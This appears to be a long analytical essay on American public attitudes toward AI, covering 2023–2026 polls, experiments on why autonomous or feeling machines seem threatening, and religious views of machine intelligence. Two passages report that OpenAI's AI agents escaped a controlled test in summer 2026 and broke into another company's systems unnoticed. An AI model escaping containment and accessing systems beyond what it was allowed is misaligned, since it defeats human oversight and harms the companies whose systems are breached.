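OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December 2022 survey, so concern jumped while the program was becoming famous. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 18% of adults had ever used ChatGPT in 2023. Most people had only heard about it, and some of what they heard was alarming. In May 2023, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% of respondents to a poll believed AI could threaten civilization. Pew did not ask people for their reasons,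 so its surveys can't show how much of the concern came from such warnings and how much from worries about jobs or cheating at school.

The flat trend in Pew's results since 2023 may also hide growing pessimism. Someone who is already more concerned than excited can't give a more negative answer, however alarmed they become. Questions about harm leave more room for change, and answers to two of them became more pessimistic between 2025 and 2026. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 44% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in April 2025, and 55% did in March 2026. Quinnipiac's figures are probably higher because Gallup also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose.

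### Young adults and the growth in use

Older Americans were more concerned than younger ones in 2021 and still were in 2025, but by 2026 adults under 30 were as concerned as most of their elders. Concern among adults under 30 rose by 13 points between 2023 and 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell every year over the same period, by 12 points in total. The national average has been steady since 2023, but it combines these opposite trends. Pew's margins of error are wider for single age groups than for the whole sample, but chance alone is unlikely to produce changes this large.

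Gallup found the same shift among adults under 30, with the share who think AI does more harm than good rising from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Worry about jobs may be one reason. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years in Pew Research Center's surveys, and from 62% to 75% in one year in Gallup's. Earlier Pew research found that young adults also largely expect AI to make human connection and creativity harder to come by.

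Younger adults are also among the heaviest users of chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 57% of those under 50 used ChatGPT, twice the share among older people. Among all adults, 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when Pew had worded the question a little differently. About a quarter used them daily. Use may not be growing steadily, since the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans using AI almost every day fell from 22% in late winter to 16% in early summer.

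Using AI does not appear to make people dislike it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Yet the country has not become more hopeful as millions more people have started using AI. A likely explanation is that people who already liked AI took it up first, and many of those who followed needed it for work or study and kept their doubts.

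People who say they know more about AI are more likely to be very concerned about it, so ignorance doesn't explain the worry either. In Quinnipiac's March survey, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. They were also more likely to be very excited (12% against 3%). Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement separately. Overall, 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned and 35% were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15% must have been both.

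### What people expect to go wrong

Practical harms rank highest when pollsters give people a list. Annenberg asked how AI would affect 13 areas of life over the next ten years, covering six in the summer of 2026 and seven earlier that year. It found that 69% expected a negative effect on privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online, 58% on jobs and 51% on the accuracy of online news. Medical research was the only area where more people expected good than harm, by 57% to 16%. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes similar results from an April Fox News poll, in which 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation.

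Jobs are the most consistent worry. In June 2026, 71% of Pew Research Center's respondents expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and Gallup found 79% expecting this within ten. Fewer people fear for themselves, though the share is higher when the question also covers reduced hours or other jobs in the household. Quinnipiac found that 30% of employed adults were concerned about their own job becoming obsolete. Annenberg asked about losing a job or having hours cut, which worried 29% of all adults, or about 41% of those who work. According to Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*, 53% worried in June that AI could put jobs in their household at risk.

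Nearly everything on these lists is a realistic threat. A respondent who simply recoils from thinking machines has no matching answer to choose, as in the Californian surveys of the 1970s. The lists therefore show which practical harms worry people most, but provide very little evidence about whether the machine itself bothers them.

### Questions closer to the machine itself

Some surveys have asked how much people would let AI decide. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 34% would let AI assist with hiring decisions if it did not make the final call, and 26% would let it assist with parole decisions. In a March Quinnipiac survey, 80% of respondents were unwilling to have a job in which an AI program directly supervised them and assigned their tasks. These answers suggest a dislike of autonomous machines, but people may just expect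 the machines to make mistakes. In the Quinnipiac survey, 76% thought they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever.

A related worry is dependence on AI. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll published in October 2026, 62% of respondents saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, as did 67% of adults under 50 (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Samuel Butler had a similar fear in 1863.

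The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) provides the best recent evidence that people see AI as a symbolic threat. Most respondents at least somewhat agreed with two statements that mention no practical harm: that using AI in science and technology would make it too hard to tell the human from the nonhuman (64.4%), and that it would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed" (59.4%).

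The statements are still ambiguous. A person who agrees that AI blurs the line between human and machine may be thinking about humanity's special place, or about a fake video of a politician. People who tend to agree with any survey statement may also have raised both figures, since 65.9% agreed that AI would "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits", slightly more than agreed with either statement of unease. If the same people answered all the questions, at least 30% must have agreed both that AI would extend human limits and that it would blur what is human. Robert Lee found a similar mixture of hope and unease about computers in 1963.

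### The polls of autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems without either company noticing at first. In September, a researcher at Anthropic, another leading AI company, resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called on the leading American AI companies to slow down together. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the call.

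Within days, the consultancy Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico, between 13 and 15 September. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

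The two articles describe the 17% differently. Blaze Media says these people believe AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, while Landymore says they are almost certain that it could. The second belief is much weaker, so the figure is poor evidence that one American in six expects AI to destroy humanity.

On 30 September, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents. Harmful use by people also concerned more respondents than autonomous agents did in the CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, which didn't make them choose between the two.

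Distrust of AI companies is part of the public's worry. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some people may therefore fear for human survival because they think the companies are reckless, rather than because artificial minds themselves frighten them. Despite this distrust, Landymore reports that only 26% of Politico's respondents dismissed those leaders' warnings about existential risk as a marketing stunt.

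Between 24 and 28 September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast" and 8% chose "too slow". Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose "too fast", by 76% to 54%. These answers partly reflect a broader feeling about the pace of change. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* notes that in September 2025, 80% of Americans thought the world in general was changing too fast.

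### Why the share runs from a third to three quarters

In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, compared with Quinnipiac's figure of 73%. The two pollsters published their results within weeks of each other, and the figures differ mostly because they used different thresholds for counting people as worried.

| Poll | What people judged | Answers counted | Share |
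|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| | | Very concerned | 38% |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September, in Blaze Media | Risk of AI destroying humanity | Moderate, significant or almost certain | 63% |
| | | Significant or almost certain | 37% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, published October, in The Pulse of NH | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | High | 33% |

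One way to think about this is to suppose that everyone has some degree of worry about extinction. A poll then measures the share of people whose worry is above a threshold:

share = P(worry > threshold)

It takes less worry to answer "somewhat concerned" than "high risk." The three polls give similar results for the stronger answers alone, at 38%, 37% and 33%. About a third of Americans seem to take the danger very seriously, and roughly another third are uneasy but less worried.

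The agreement may be partly luck, because being concerned about something is different from judging it a high risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might reasonably be very concerned, given that everyone would die, and still not call the risk high. The ABC poll also asked about extinction alongside more familiar dangers, which may have made it seem remote by comparison. In that poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs.

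How divided the parties look also depends on which level of concern is counted. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, a gap of 21 points. Including those who were somewhat concerned raises the figures to 89% and 78% and narrows the gap to 11 points.

Far fewer people single out AI when asked to compare dangers than express worry when asked about AI alone. In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans which of several dangers, including nuclear war, was most likely to cause human extinction. Only 4% chose AI, in a year when 61% thought AI could threaten civilization. Someone who thinks nuclear war is slightly more likely than AI to end humanity has to choose nuclear war, so the low share is compatible with widespread worry about both.

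People who believe AI is dangerous don't necessarily care much about it as a political issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. About 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, only about 2% thought extinction likely and did name it. So roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely named AI as a top issue, hardly more than the 6% among all voters.

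The end of humanity ranks lower than one might expect. Some of these voters may think extinction is centuries away, and others may have ticked "likely" without much thought. Others may feel helpless, like the Minnesota truck driver who brought up *The Terminator* and told the AP, according to the Los Angeles Times, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Jain's survey took place before the summer's incidents, so the issue may matter more to voters now.

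### Did the summer change opinion?

The autumn polls alone can't show that the incidents frightened anyone, because Americans were already pessimistic about AI before the incidents. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March, 57% thought AI's costs outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the reverse, according to The Washington Times (2026). Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in May, 51% were pessimistic about AI's effects on society and 25% were optimistic. Detecting a change would require polls that asked the same question before and after the incidents.

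Quinnipiac did so in March and September. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives went from 55% to 53%. If the September poll had the same margin of error as the March one, the true change was between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 3, which rules out a large shift towards pessimism on this question. The share had risen 11 points between April 2025 and March, months before OpenAI's disclosure.

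In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% of respondents said AI was having a negative effect on society, The Straits Times reports. That was up from 36% in August and the highest share since Ipsos began asking the question in March. Each poll has a margin of error of 3 points, so the rise could be chance. The record high is also weak evidence of growing worry, because if Ipsos had asked every month and opinion had never changed, the latest of the seven polls would still have shown the highest share about one time in seven.

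The Annenberg survey has the best design for measuring change because the same 1,241 people answered both waves, the first in February and March and the second from 16 June to 19 July. This removes most of the random variation that comes from drawing two separate samples. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country fell slightly, from 41.9% to 39.5%, a difference well within what chance could produce. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, which shows that the survey could detect a change in opinion. Its weakness is that the second wave ended before most of the summer's disclosures.

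Answers about the pace of AI show little sign of a shift either. In February, Gottfried and colleagues at Pew found that 63% of respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly. The share was 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll in May and 64% in an AP-NORC poll in late September. The pollsters used different answer options, and Pew's included "not sure", which 16% chose, so small differences between these figures aren't meaningful. But if alarm had grown enough to change the public's view of AI, the September figure should have been well above the earlier ones.

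Still, 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news of the companies' calls for a slowdown. Many of them may have taken it as confirming what they already thought.

The events could still have changed beliefs about extinction, since none of these repeated questions was about that. In June, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, and in the autumn 33% of adults called the risk high, but the wording and populations differ. There is a hint in Quinnipiac's two surveys that the change was small. In March, 38% were very concerned about AI in general, and in September 38% were very concerned that it could threaten human survival. That may be a coincidence, but we would also expect it if many people have a settled feeling about AI and report it whichever danger the interviewer mentions. In that case, the share concerned about human survival might have been nearly as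 high in March as the 73% recorded in September.

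## What is it about a machine mind that frightens people?

Polls show how many people are uneasy about AI, but they rarely identify which feature of a machine makes people uneasy. Experiments are better at this. A psychologist describes the same machine in two ways, randomly assigns each participant to read one description, and compares the reactions. If the people who read that a robot has emotions are more disturbed than the others, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, then the emotions caused it.

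Experimental results seem to conflict. Some suggest that machines become creepy when they seem to feel. Others suggest that machines become threatening when they act on their own, and that apparent feelings make little difference.

### Machines that seem to feel

Masahiro Mori, a Japanese roboticist, suggested in 1970 that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots are almost human and suddenly repellent. Researchers call this dip the uncanny valley. Many explanations of it concern appearance, such as lifelike eyes in a doll's face. Gray and Wegner's *Feeling robots and human zombies* proposes instead that a humanlike appearance leads people to see a mind in the robot, and that its apparent ability to feel unnerves them more than its apparent ability to plan and act.

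*The eyes are the window to the uncanny valley* begins with an experiment in which people saw a robot either from the front, with its humanlike face, or from behind, with its wiring exposed. Participants who found the humanlike robot more unsettling also thought it more able to feel, and this difference in perceived feeling statistically accounted for the difference in unease. This is only a correlation, and someone who already finds a robot creepy may be quicker to imagine that it has feelings.

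Gray and Wegner therefore tested people's reactions to machines without showing a face. They described a machine that could feel "hunger, fear and other emotions", a computer capable of self-control and planning, or an ordinary computer. People found the feeling machine the most unnerving. In a final experiment, a man who couldn't feel pain, pleasure or fear unnerved people more than a man who couldn't plan. People seem to expect humans to have feelings and machines to have none, and to be disturbed when either expectation is wrong.

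However, hunger and fear are also motives, so some of the unease could have been about what the machine might do to get what it wants or to defend itself.

Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020), in *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, ran four online experiments with descriptions of a new generation of robots. Participants found a robot with feelings eerier than one with agency, meaning it could plan ahead and control itself, and they found the robot with agency eerier than one with no mind. *Mind reading machines*, summarising this line of research, reports that people accept machines with feelings less readily than machines with agency, and often find them eerier.

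In Stein and Ohler's *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind* (2017), 92 people watched two digital characters have an emotional conversation in virtual reality. Everyone saw the same scene, but some were told that humans controlled the characters and others that a computer did, and some were told that the conversation was scripted and others that it was spontaneous. The characters seemed eerier to people who believed a computer was producing the conversation by itself.

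This experiment is good evidence that appearance alone doesn't cause the eeriness, since the characters looked the same in every version. It is weaker evidence about whether feeling causes it, because the characters also expressed emotion in every version. Viewers who thought they were watching a computer differed in whether they thought it was reciting lines or acting independently. Independence may have made the emotion seem real, or it may have been eerie on its own.

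### A threat to human uniqueness

If machines with feelings are eerie only because they are surprising, the eeriness should fade as people get used to them. But if they are eerie because they have something people regard as uniquely human, better machines could be even eerier.

Stein and Ohler favour the second explanation. They connect the uncanniness of digital minds with a threat to human distinctiveness, and suggest that people regard empathy and social understanding as especially human. If people have fallen back on emotion as what makes humans special, as Hong argued critics did in the 1960s, a machine with emotions would take that away too.

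For *Blurring Human–Machine Distinctions* (2016), Francesco Ferrari, Maria Paola Paladino and Jolanda Jetten showed people pictures of mechanical-looking robots, robots with a roughly human shape, and androids that could almost pass for people. Participants expected the androids to do the most damage to humans and to human identity. People who thought the robots blurred the line between humans and machines also expected more damage. A picture shows very little about what a robot can do, so the extra threat, which is mainly symbolic, probably came from the resemblance.

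In a doctoral dissertation, Ratajczyk analysed more than 220,000 YouTube comments and found that the more humanlike a robot was, the more negative the comments about it were. People who comment on robot videos may not be typical of the public, however. In his experiments, feelings of eeriness depended on how strongly people believed that humans have an inner nature nothing else shares (an essentialist belief about human uniqueness).

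The threat to human uniqueness can't explain every result. Pauketat and colleagues cite research in which people found nonhumans more threatening when they had capacities considered uniquely human, such as wisdom or autonomy, than when they had capacities that animals share, such as pain. The machine Gray and Wegner described could feel hunger and fear, but so can a chicken, so it shouldn't have threatened anyone's idea of what is special about humans. Surprise explains their result better, while the threat to uniqueness better fits Stein and Ohler's characters, who seemed to sympathise with each other.

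Autonomy can also threaten people's sense of human uniqueness. In *Can we control it?* (2017), Jakub Złotowski, Kumar Yogeeswaran and Christoph Bartneck showed Americans a video of robots and told some viewers that the robots could disregard human commands. Those viewers saw a greater threat to human identity, safety and resources than the others did, and were more opposed to robotics research.

### Outsiders and unsuitable tools

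Some people may object to a machine simply because it isn't one of us. People often judge a whole outgroup, a group they don't belong to, by what one member does. Pauketat and colleagues cite studies in which one AI's actions changed people's judgments of AI in general.

Judging other machines by what one machine does looks like prejudice, but it is more reasonable than judging a nation by one rude foreigner. A program that deceives its users may share its code with thousands of copies, and if one company has built a machine with a dangerous ability, other companies can probably build one too. To show that outgroup feeling adds to the fear, an experiment would have to keep a machine's abilities and behaviour the same and vary only whether people thought of it as an outsider.

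Julian De Freitas and colleagues reviewed research on why people resist AI in *Psychological factors underlying attitudes toward AI tools* (2023). They described five perceptions behind the resistance: that AI is opaque, emotionless, rigid, autonomous and not human. People can't follow an opaque system's reasoning, and a rigid system can't adapt to an individual case.

Some of these complaints conflict. A machine that rigidly follows its rules is hardly autonomous, and giving a machine emotions would answer one complaint but might make it eerier. People may want different things from machines in different jobs. A therapist's work seems to require feelings, while in a calculator they would be useless and strange. Wagman's students seem to have judged computers this way, accepting them in record-keeping but objecting to them in counselling.

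The review also covers more than fear. Someone who isn't afraid of an AI can still refuse its medical advice because they think it can't understand their case.

### An assistant called Corion

Pauketat and colleagues ran the experiments that most directly separate feeling from autonomy. In their pilot studies, 374 Americans explained what "autonomy" and "sentience" meant to them or helped test descriptions. People associated autonomy with free will, independence and choosing one's own goals. They associated sentience with pain, pleasure and emotion, but also with self-awareness, human-like intelligence and free will. Many people therefore already think of a sentient machine as partly autonomous.

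The four main experiments had 2,702 American participants. The researchers preregistered them, filing their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data so they couldn't choose a hypothesis to fit the results. Participants read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems and searches for information.

The autonomous Corion "can turn themselves on at any time". When a breeze cools the room, it switches itself on, drops its calculations and spends a long time reading about wind and heat. The version without autonomy stays off until someone turns it on. The sentient Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze and remains content long afterwards, while the version without sentience feels nothing. Everyone then read about Corion's day at work, when the boss blames it for a mistake and makes it work overtime while its colleagues stop.

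Participants rated Corion's mental capacities, then gave their opinions of robots and AI in general. Perceived harm was the average of their answers to three statements on a seven-point scale, including one that robots and AI may harm future generations. Support for bans was the average of their answers to three more statements, which covered global bans on developing AI-enhanced humans and sentient AI, among other things.

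Psychologists often report the size of such an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

In the first experiment, autonomy raised perceived harm by d = 0.28. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the autonomous version would be more worried than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if autonomy had no effect.

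| Experiment | People | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | d = 0.28 | Not varied | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | d = 0.32 | Raised it |
| 3 | 741 | d ≈ 0.24 | No clear effect | Lowered it |
| 4 | 1,451 | d ≈ 0.11 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The approximate values come from the formula d ≈ 2 × √(F / residual degrees of freedom), where F is the published statistic that measures an effect's size relative to chance variation.

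Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it, but the effect was small. In the largest experiment, someone who read the autonomous version had about a 53% chance of being more worried than someone who read the other version. Estimates from small samples vary more, so the three results are best weighted by sample size, which gives an average d of about 0.16.

Sentience raised perceived harm only in the second experiment, where the text didn't mention autonomy. Readers of the sentient version still rated Corion's autonomy about 37 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than other readers did. They seem to have assumed that a machine with feelings also has a will of its own. The third and fourth experiments described both capacities, so readers had less reason to guess, and sentience had no clear effect on perceived harm.

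The researchers think sentience can be threatening because it makes people think of autonomy, and an exploratory analysis of the fourth experiment supported this. Another possible explanation is that news about AI had changed how people reacted to the idea of a feeling machine by the time of the third experiment, which the researchers ran after ChatGPT's release.

The third experiment gives clearer evidence than the largest one that autonomy worries people more than sentience does. Its estimate was 0.24 for autonomy and almost zero for sentience. In the largest experiment, the estimate was 0.11 for autonomy and no more than about 0.06 in either direction for sentience, each with a margin of error of about 0.10. Only the autonomy estimate differs detectably from zero, and only just. The two estimates are too close to show, on their own, that autonomy worries people more.

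The experiments also offer a test of the fear in *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, where mistreated creations with feelings take revenge. Corion's unfair overtime gave it a grievance. If readers had feared revenge, a Corion with both feelings and autonomy should have worried them more than the separate effects of the two would predict. Neither experiment found this extra effect. In the third, the combined version was more worrying than the merely sentient one, but not clearly more than the merely autonomous one. This is weak evidence against a widespread fear of resentful machines, because such effects are hard to detect and the text emphasized Corion's pleasure. Pauketat and colleagues also cite a study in which an AI with both thought and emotion was scarier than one with either alone.

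Reading about an autonomous Corion made people more worried about AI but also more inclined to think that robots and AI deserve respect. Reading about a sentient Corion also increased this moral concern.

All of these findings come from people who spent a few minutes reading about an invented assistant, Corion. Its independence was also harmless, since it only read about the weather, whereas the OpenAI agents of summer 2026 broke into another company's systems. A real machine that surprised its owner could have a much larger effect.

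The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, gave the same survey to 1,510 Prolific users and 1,099 people from a nationally representative sample in late 2024. The Prolific users saw less threat from AI, averaging 4.47 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.72, and 64% of them had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the national sample. Each participant read a randomly chosen description of Corion, so comparisons between the descriptions are still fair. But autonomy could have a larger or smaller effect on people who have never used a chatbot.

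### Why more worry did not mean more support for bans

Autonomy did not detectably raise support for bans in any of the three experiments. Yet people who expected more harm from AI tended to support bans more, with correlations of 0.51, 0.49, 0.45 and 0.58 in the four experiments. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect positive one.

Worry and support for bans are correlated, but the worry may not cause the support. People who distrust technology in general might both expect harm and favour bans, and people who agree with any statement would score high on both measures. Support for bans could also increase worry, if people who have already decided that AI should be stopped are more willing to call it harmful.

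But the gap between worry and support for bans appears even if worry does cause support, because autonomy raised worry by so little. Suppose that the whole correlation in the fourth experiment arose because worry makes people support bans. We can then estimate how much autonomy should have raised support by multiplying its effect on worry by the correlation:

expected effect on support for bans ≈ 0.11 × 0.58 ≈ 0.06

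That is smaller than the margin of error of about 0.10, so an experiment of this size would usually miss it. For the first experiment, the same calculation predicts an effect of 0.28 × 0.51, or about 0.14. The estimate was 0.12, close to the prediction but too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 254 people. The experiments therefore can't rule out that fear influences policy views, but they do show that reading about one autonomous assistant has at most a small effect on those views.

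The bans also matched the worry poorly. Someone alarmed by an assistant that chooses its own goals might want a law against machines that do so, but Pauketat and colleagues offered bans on AI-enhanced humans and on sentient AI, neither of which would necessarily stop a machine like Corion. The policy in the experiment by Złotowski and colleagues fitted the fear better. Viewers who believed the robots could disregard commands were more opposed to robotics research, which could produce more such robots.

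Support for a ban also depends on whom people trust. Pauketat (2026) reports in *2025 End of Year Summary* that perceived risk and trust in government, the AI industry and AI systems all predict support for regulation. Two people who are equally afraid of a machine can disagree about a ban because only one thinks the government would enforce it sensibly.

### What surveys find about machines that feel

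While the experiments measure what changes attitudes, the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey measures how common those attitudes are. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation where several of the Corion researchers work, has run the survey with nationally representative samples of Americans since 2021.

Only a minority of people think sentient machines already exist. In 2023, 20% thought some AI systems were sentient and 10% thought ChatGPT was. In late 2024, according to Pauketat and colleagues, 17% thought sentient AI existed, 45% thought it didn't and 38% were not sure. But people expect it soon. In 2023, the median guess was five years, the same as for superintelligence.

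In 2021, 51% of survey respondents thought AI might harm them personally, 69% thought it might harm people in the United States, and 65% thought it might harm future generations. Perceived harm had risen by 2023, when 48% also agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 27% trusted the creators of an AI to keep control of its current and future versions. This low figure may partly reflect distrust of the creators, but it also suggests that people worry about machines acting on their own.

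AIMS usually excludes people who answer "no opinion", so its percentages can look higher than those of other polls. If a fifth of a sample had no opinion, a reported 48% would be about 38% of everyone surveyed.

Support for banning the development of sentience in AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024, with a margin of error of about 3 points for the last figure. Each four-point rise could be chance, but the eight-point rise over the whole period probably isn't. Another Sentience Institute survey in 2023 found 69% support for a ban on sentient AI, and the difference from 62% is probably due to wording. In the same year, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

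Supporting a ban on sentient AI doesn't necessarily mean fearing it. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 71% agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, and 38% supported legal rights for it. Many people must therefore believe that machines with feelings would deserve respect and also that nobody should build them. These views are consistent if people worry that the machines would be mistreated, just as someone who thinks a farm is cruel may want fewer animals bred for it. The survey can't show how many people support a ban to protect the machines and how many to protect themselves.

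Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked more directly about danger. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 American adults, recruited through Prolific, and 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. They defined subjective experience as having a point of view from which one sees, hears or feels pleasure and pain.

Fifty-nine percent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14% disagreed. Among the researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Knowing how AI works therefore doesn't stop many people from thinking such systems are riskier, though it may make them less likely to think so. Only 6.2% of the researchers who received the invitation took part, so those who did may not be typical of their field.

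The public's answer seems to conflict with the later Corion experiments, in which sentience had no clear effect on perceived harm. But Dreksler and colleagues didn't specify whether the feeling machine was autonomous. Most of their public respondents also thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books, while most researchers didn't think it necessary for any task in the survey. A person who thinks advanced work requires feelings may imagine a feeling machine as highly capable, and call it dangerous for that reason.

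The two groups gave similar forecasts. The public's median estimate of the chance that AI already had subjective experience was 5%, rising to 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. The researchers' estimates were 1%, 25% and 70%. The public's median estimate of the chance that AI would never have it was 25%, compared with 10% among researchers.

The public was much less enthusiastic about bans than in AIMS. Only 31% thought governments should ban AI with subjective experience, while 41% disagreed. A larger share, 41%, thought developers should never choose to build it, and 31% disagreed. Each respondent saw half of the governance statements, so these figures have margins of error of about 5 points.

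The kind of sample explains part of the difference from AIMS. Pauketat and colleagues found that 57% of Prolific users supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 66% of the national sample. Answer options explain some of the rest. Dreksler and colleagues included people who chose a neutral answer or "I don't know" in the total. Without them, support for a government ban rises from 31% to 43%. That is still well below the 57% Pauketat and colleagues found, so some of the gap probably comes from the wording. With the same people excluded, 57% thought developers should never build such systems. Respondents may have found it easier to say that nobody should build a feeling machine than that the government should forbid it.

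The public was more united on milder measures. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 85% thought developers should start putting safeguards in place now, and 66% favoured immediate regulation. The safeguards question didn't specify whom they would protect, and Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't separate concern about harm to humans from concern about harm to AI.

Both groups tended to agree that AI with subjective experience should have some moral protections, such as respect and legal protection. They were much less willing to give it autonomy or civil and political rights. Many people therefore seem ready to treat a feeling machine kindly as long as it doesn't run its own affairs. This is what we would expect if autonomy is what makes machines seem dangerous.

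### Why a machine can be eerie without seeming dangerous

Eeriness and perceived danger are different reactions. A wax figure can be eerie even though nobody expects it to attack, and a lorry with failed brakes is terrifying but not eerie. Gray and Wegner measured how unnerving people found a machine, while Pauketat and colleagues measured how much harm people expected from AI in general. A machine's apparent capacity to feel can therefore matter more for eeriness, and its autonomy more for perceived danger, without the findings conflicting.

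The experiments also differed in what they compared feeling with. Gray and Wegner, and Appel and colleagues, compared it with planning and self-control. Neither requires a machine to choose its own goals, which the autonomous Corion did. People could find a machine with feelings eerier than one that can plan, and still expect more harm from one that chooses its own goals.

The two reactions probably overlap, because people who are told a machine has feelings tend to assume it also has a will. The hungry, fearful machine in Gray and Wegner's experiment may have unnerved participants partly because they wondered what it would do about its hunger. Stein and Ohler's characters seemed eerier to people who thought a computer was speaking for itself, so independence may also contribute to eeriness.

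An experiment could separate these explanations by describing a machine that has feelings but can't act on its own, and measuring both eeriness and expected harm. If people still find the machine eerie, its feelings are enough to unsettle them, but if they don't, they were worried about its behaviour. Pauketat and colleagues included such a machine in their third and fourth experiments, but they measured only expected harm and left uncanny reactions for future research. They also acknowledge that people find this machine harder to imagine than one that is autonomous but feels nothing, so some participants may have assumed Corion could act on its own despite the description.

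## How do religious traditions judge machine intelligence?

The Catholic Church and the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, both hold that no machine has the same standing as a human being. They base this on what a machine is rather than how it behaves. Yet some religious statements on AI tell believers not to fear it. Several Buddhist writers think machines could one day have minds in the full sense. A few Christian writers fear that demons may already be speaking through machines.

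### Arguments from doctrine

Believers who call machine intelligence inhuman draw on several arguments, which are easier to judge apart. The argument from the soul goes as follows.

1. Understanding truth and choosing freely are acts of a rational soul.
2. Only God creates such souls, and he has not given them to machines.
3. Therefore a machine can't understand or choose, whatever it appears to do.

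Alan Turing answered the objection that machines lack souls by saying that God could give a machine one if he wished. This works best against someone who thinks of the soul as a separate thing that lives in the body. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note comparing human and artificial intelligence, rejects that view and describes body and soul as forming a single nature. On this view, nobody could add a soul to a finished computer. An omnipotent God could still create a new kind of creature with both body and soul, so the argument against machine souls rests on the belief that he hasn't.

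A second argument starts from the biblical teaching that God made humans in his own image.

1. Human worth comes from bearing God's image and doesn't depend on ability.
2. Machines are human products and don't bear that image.
3. Therefore no machine has the worth of a person, however capable it becomes.

The Vatican argues that human worth does not depend on ability, and uses this to defend the dignity of unborn children, unconscious people and old people who are suffering. The argument also offers believers protection against a symbolic threat, because a superintelligence would not reduce human worth if that worth never depended on intelligence.

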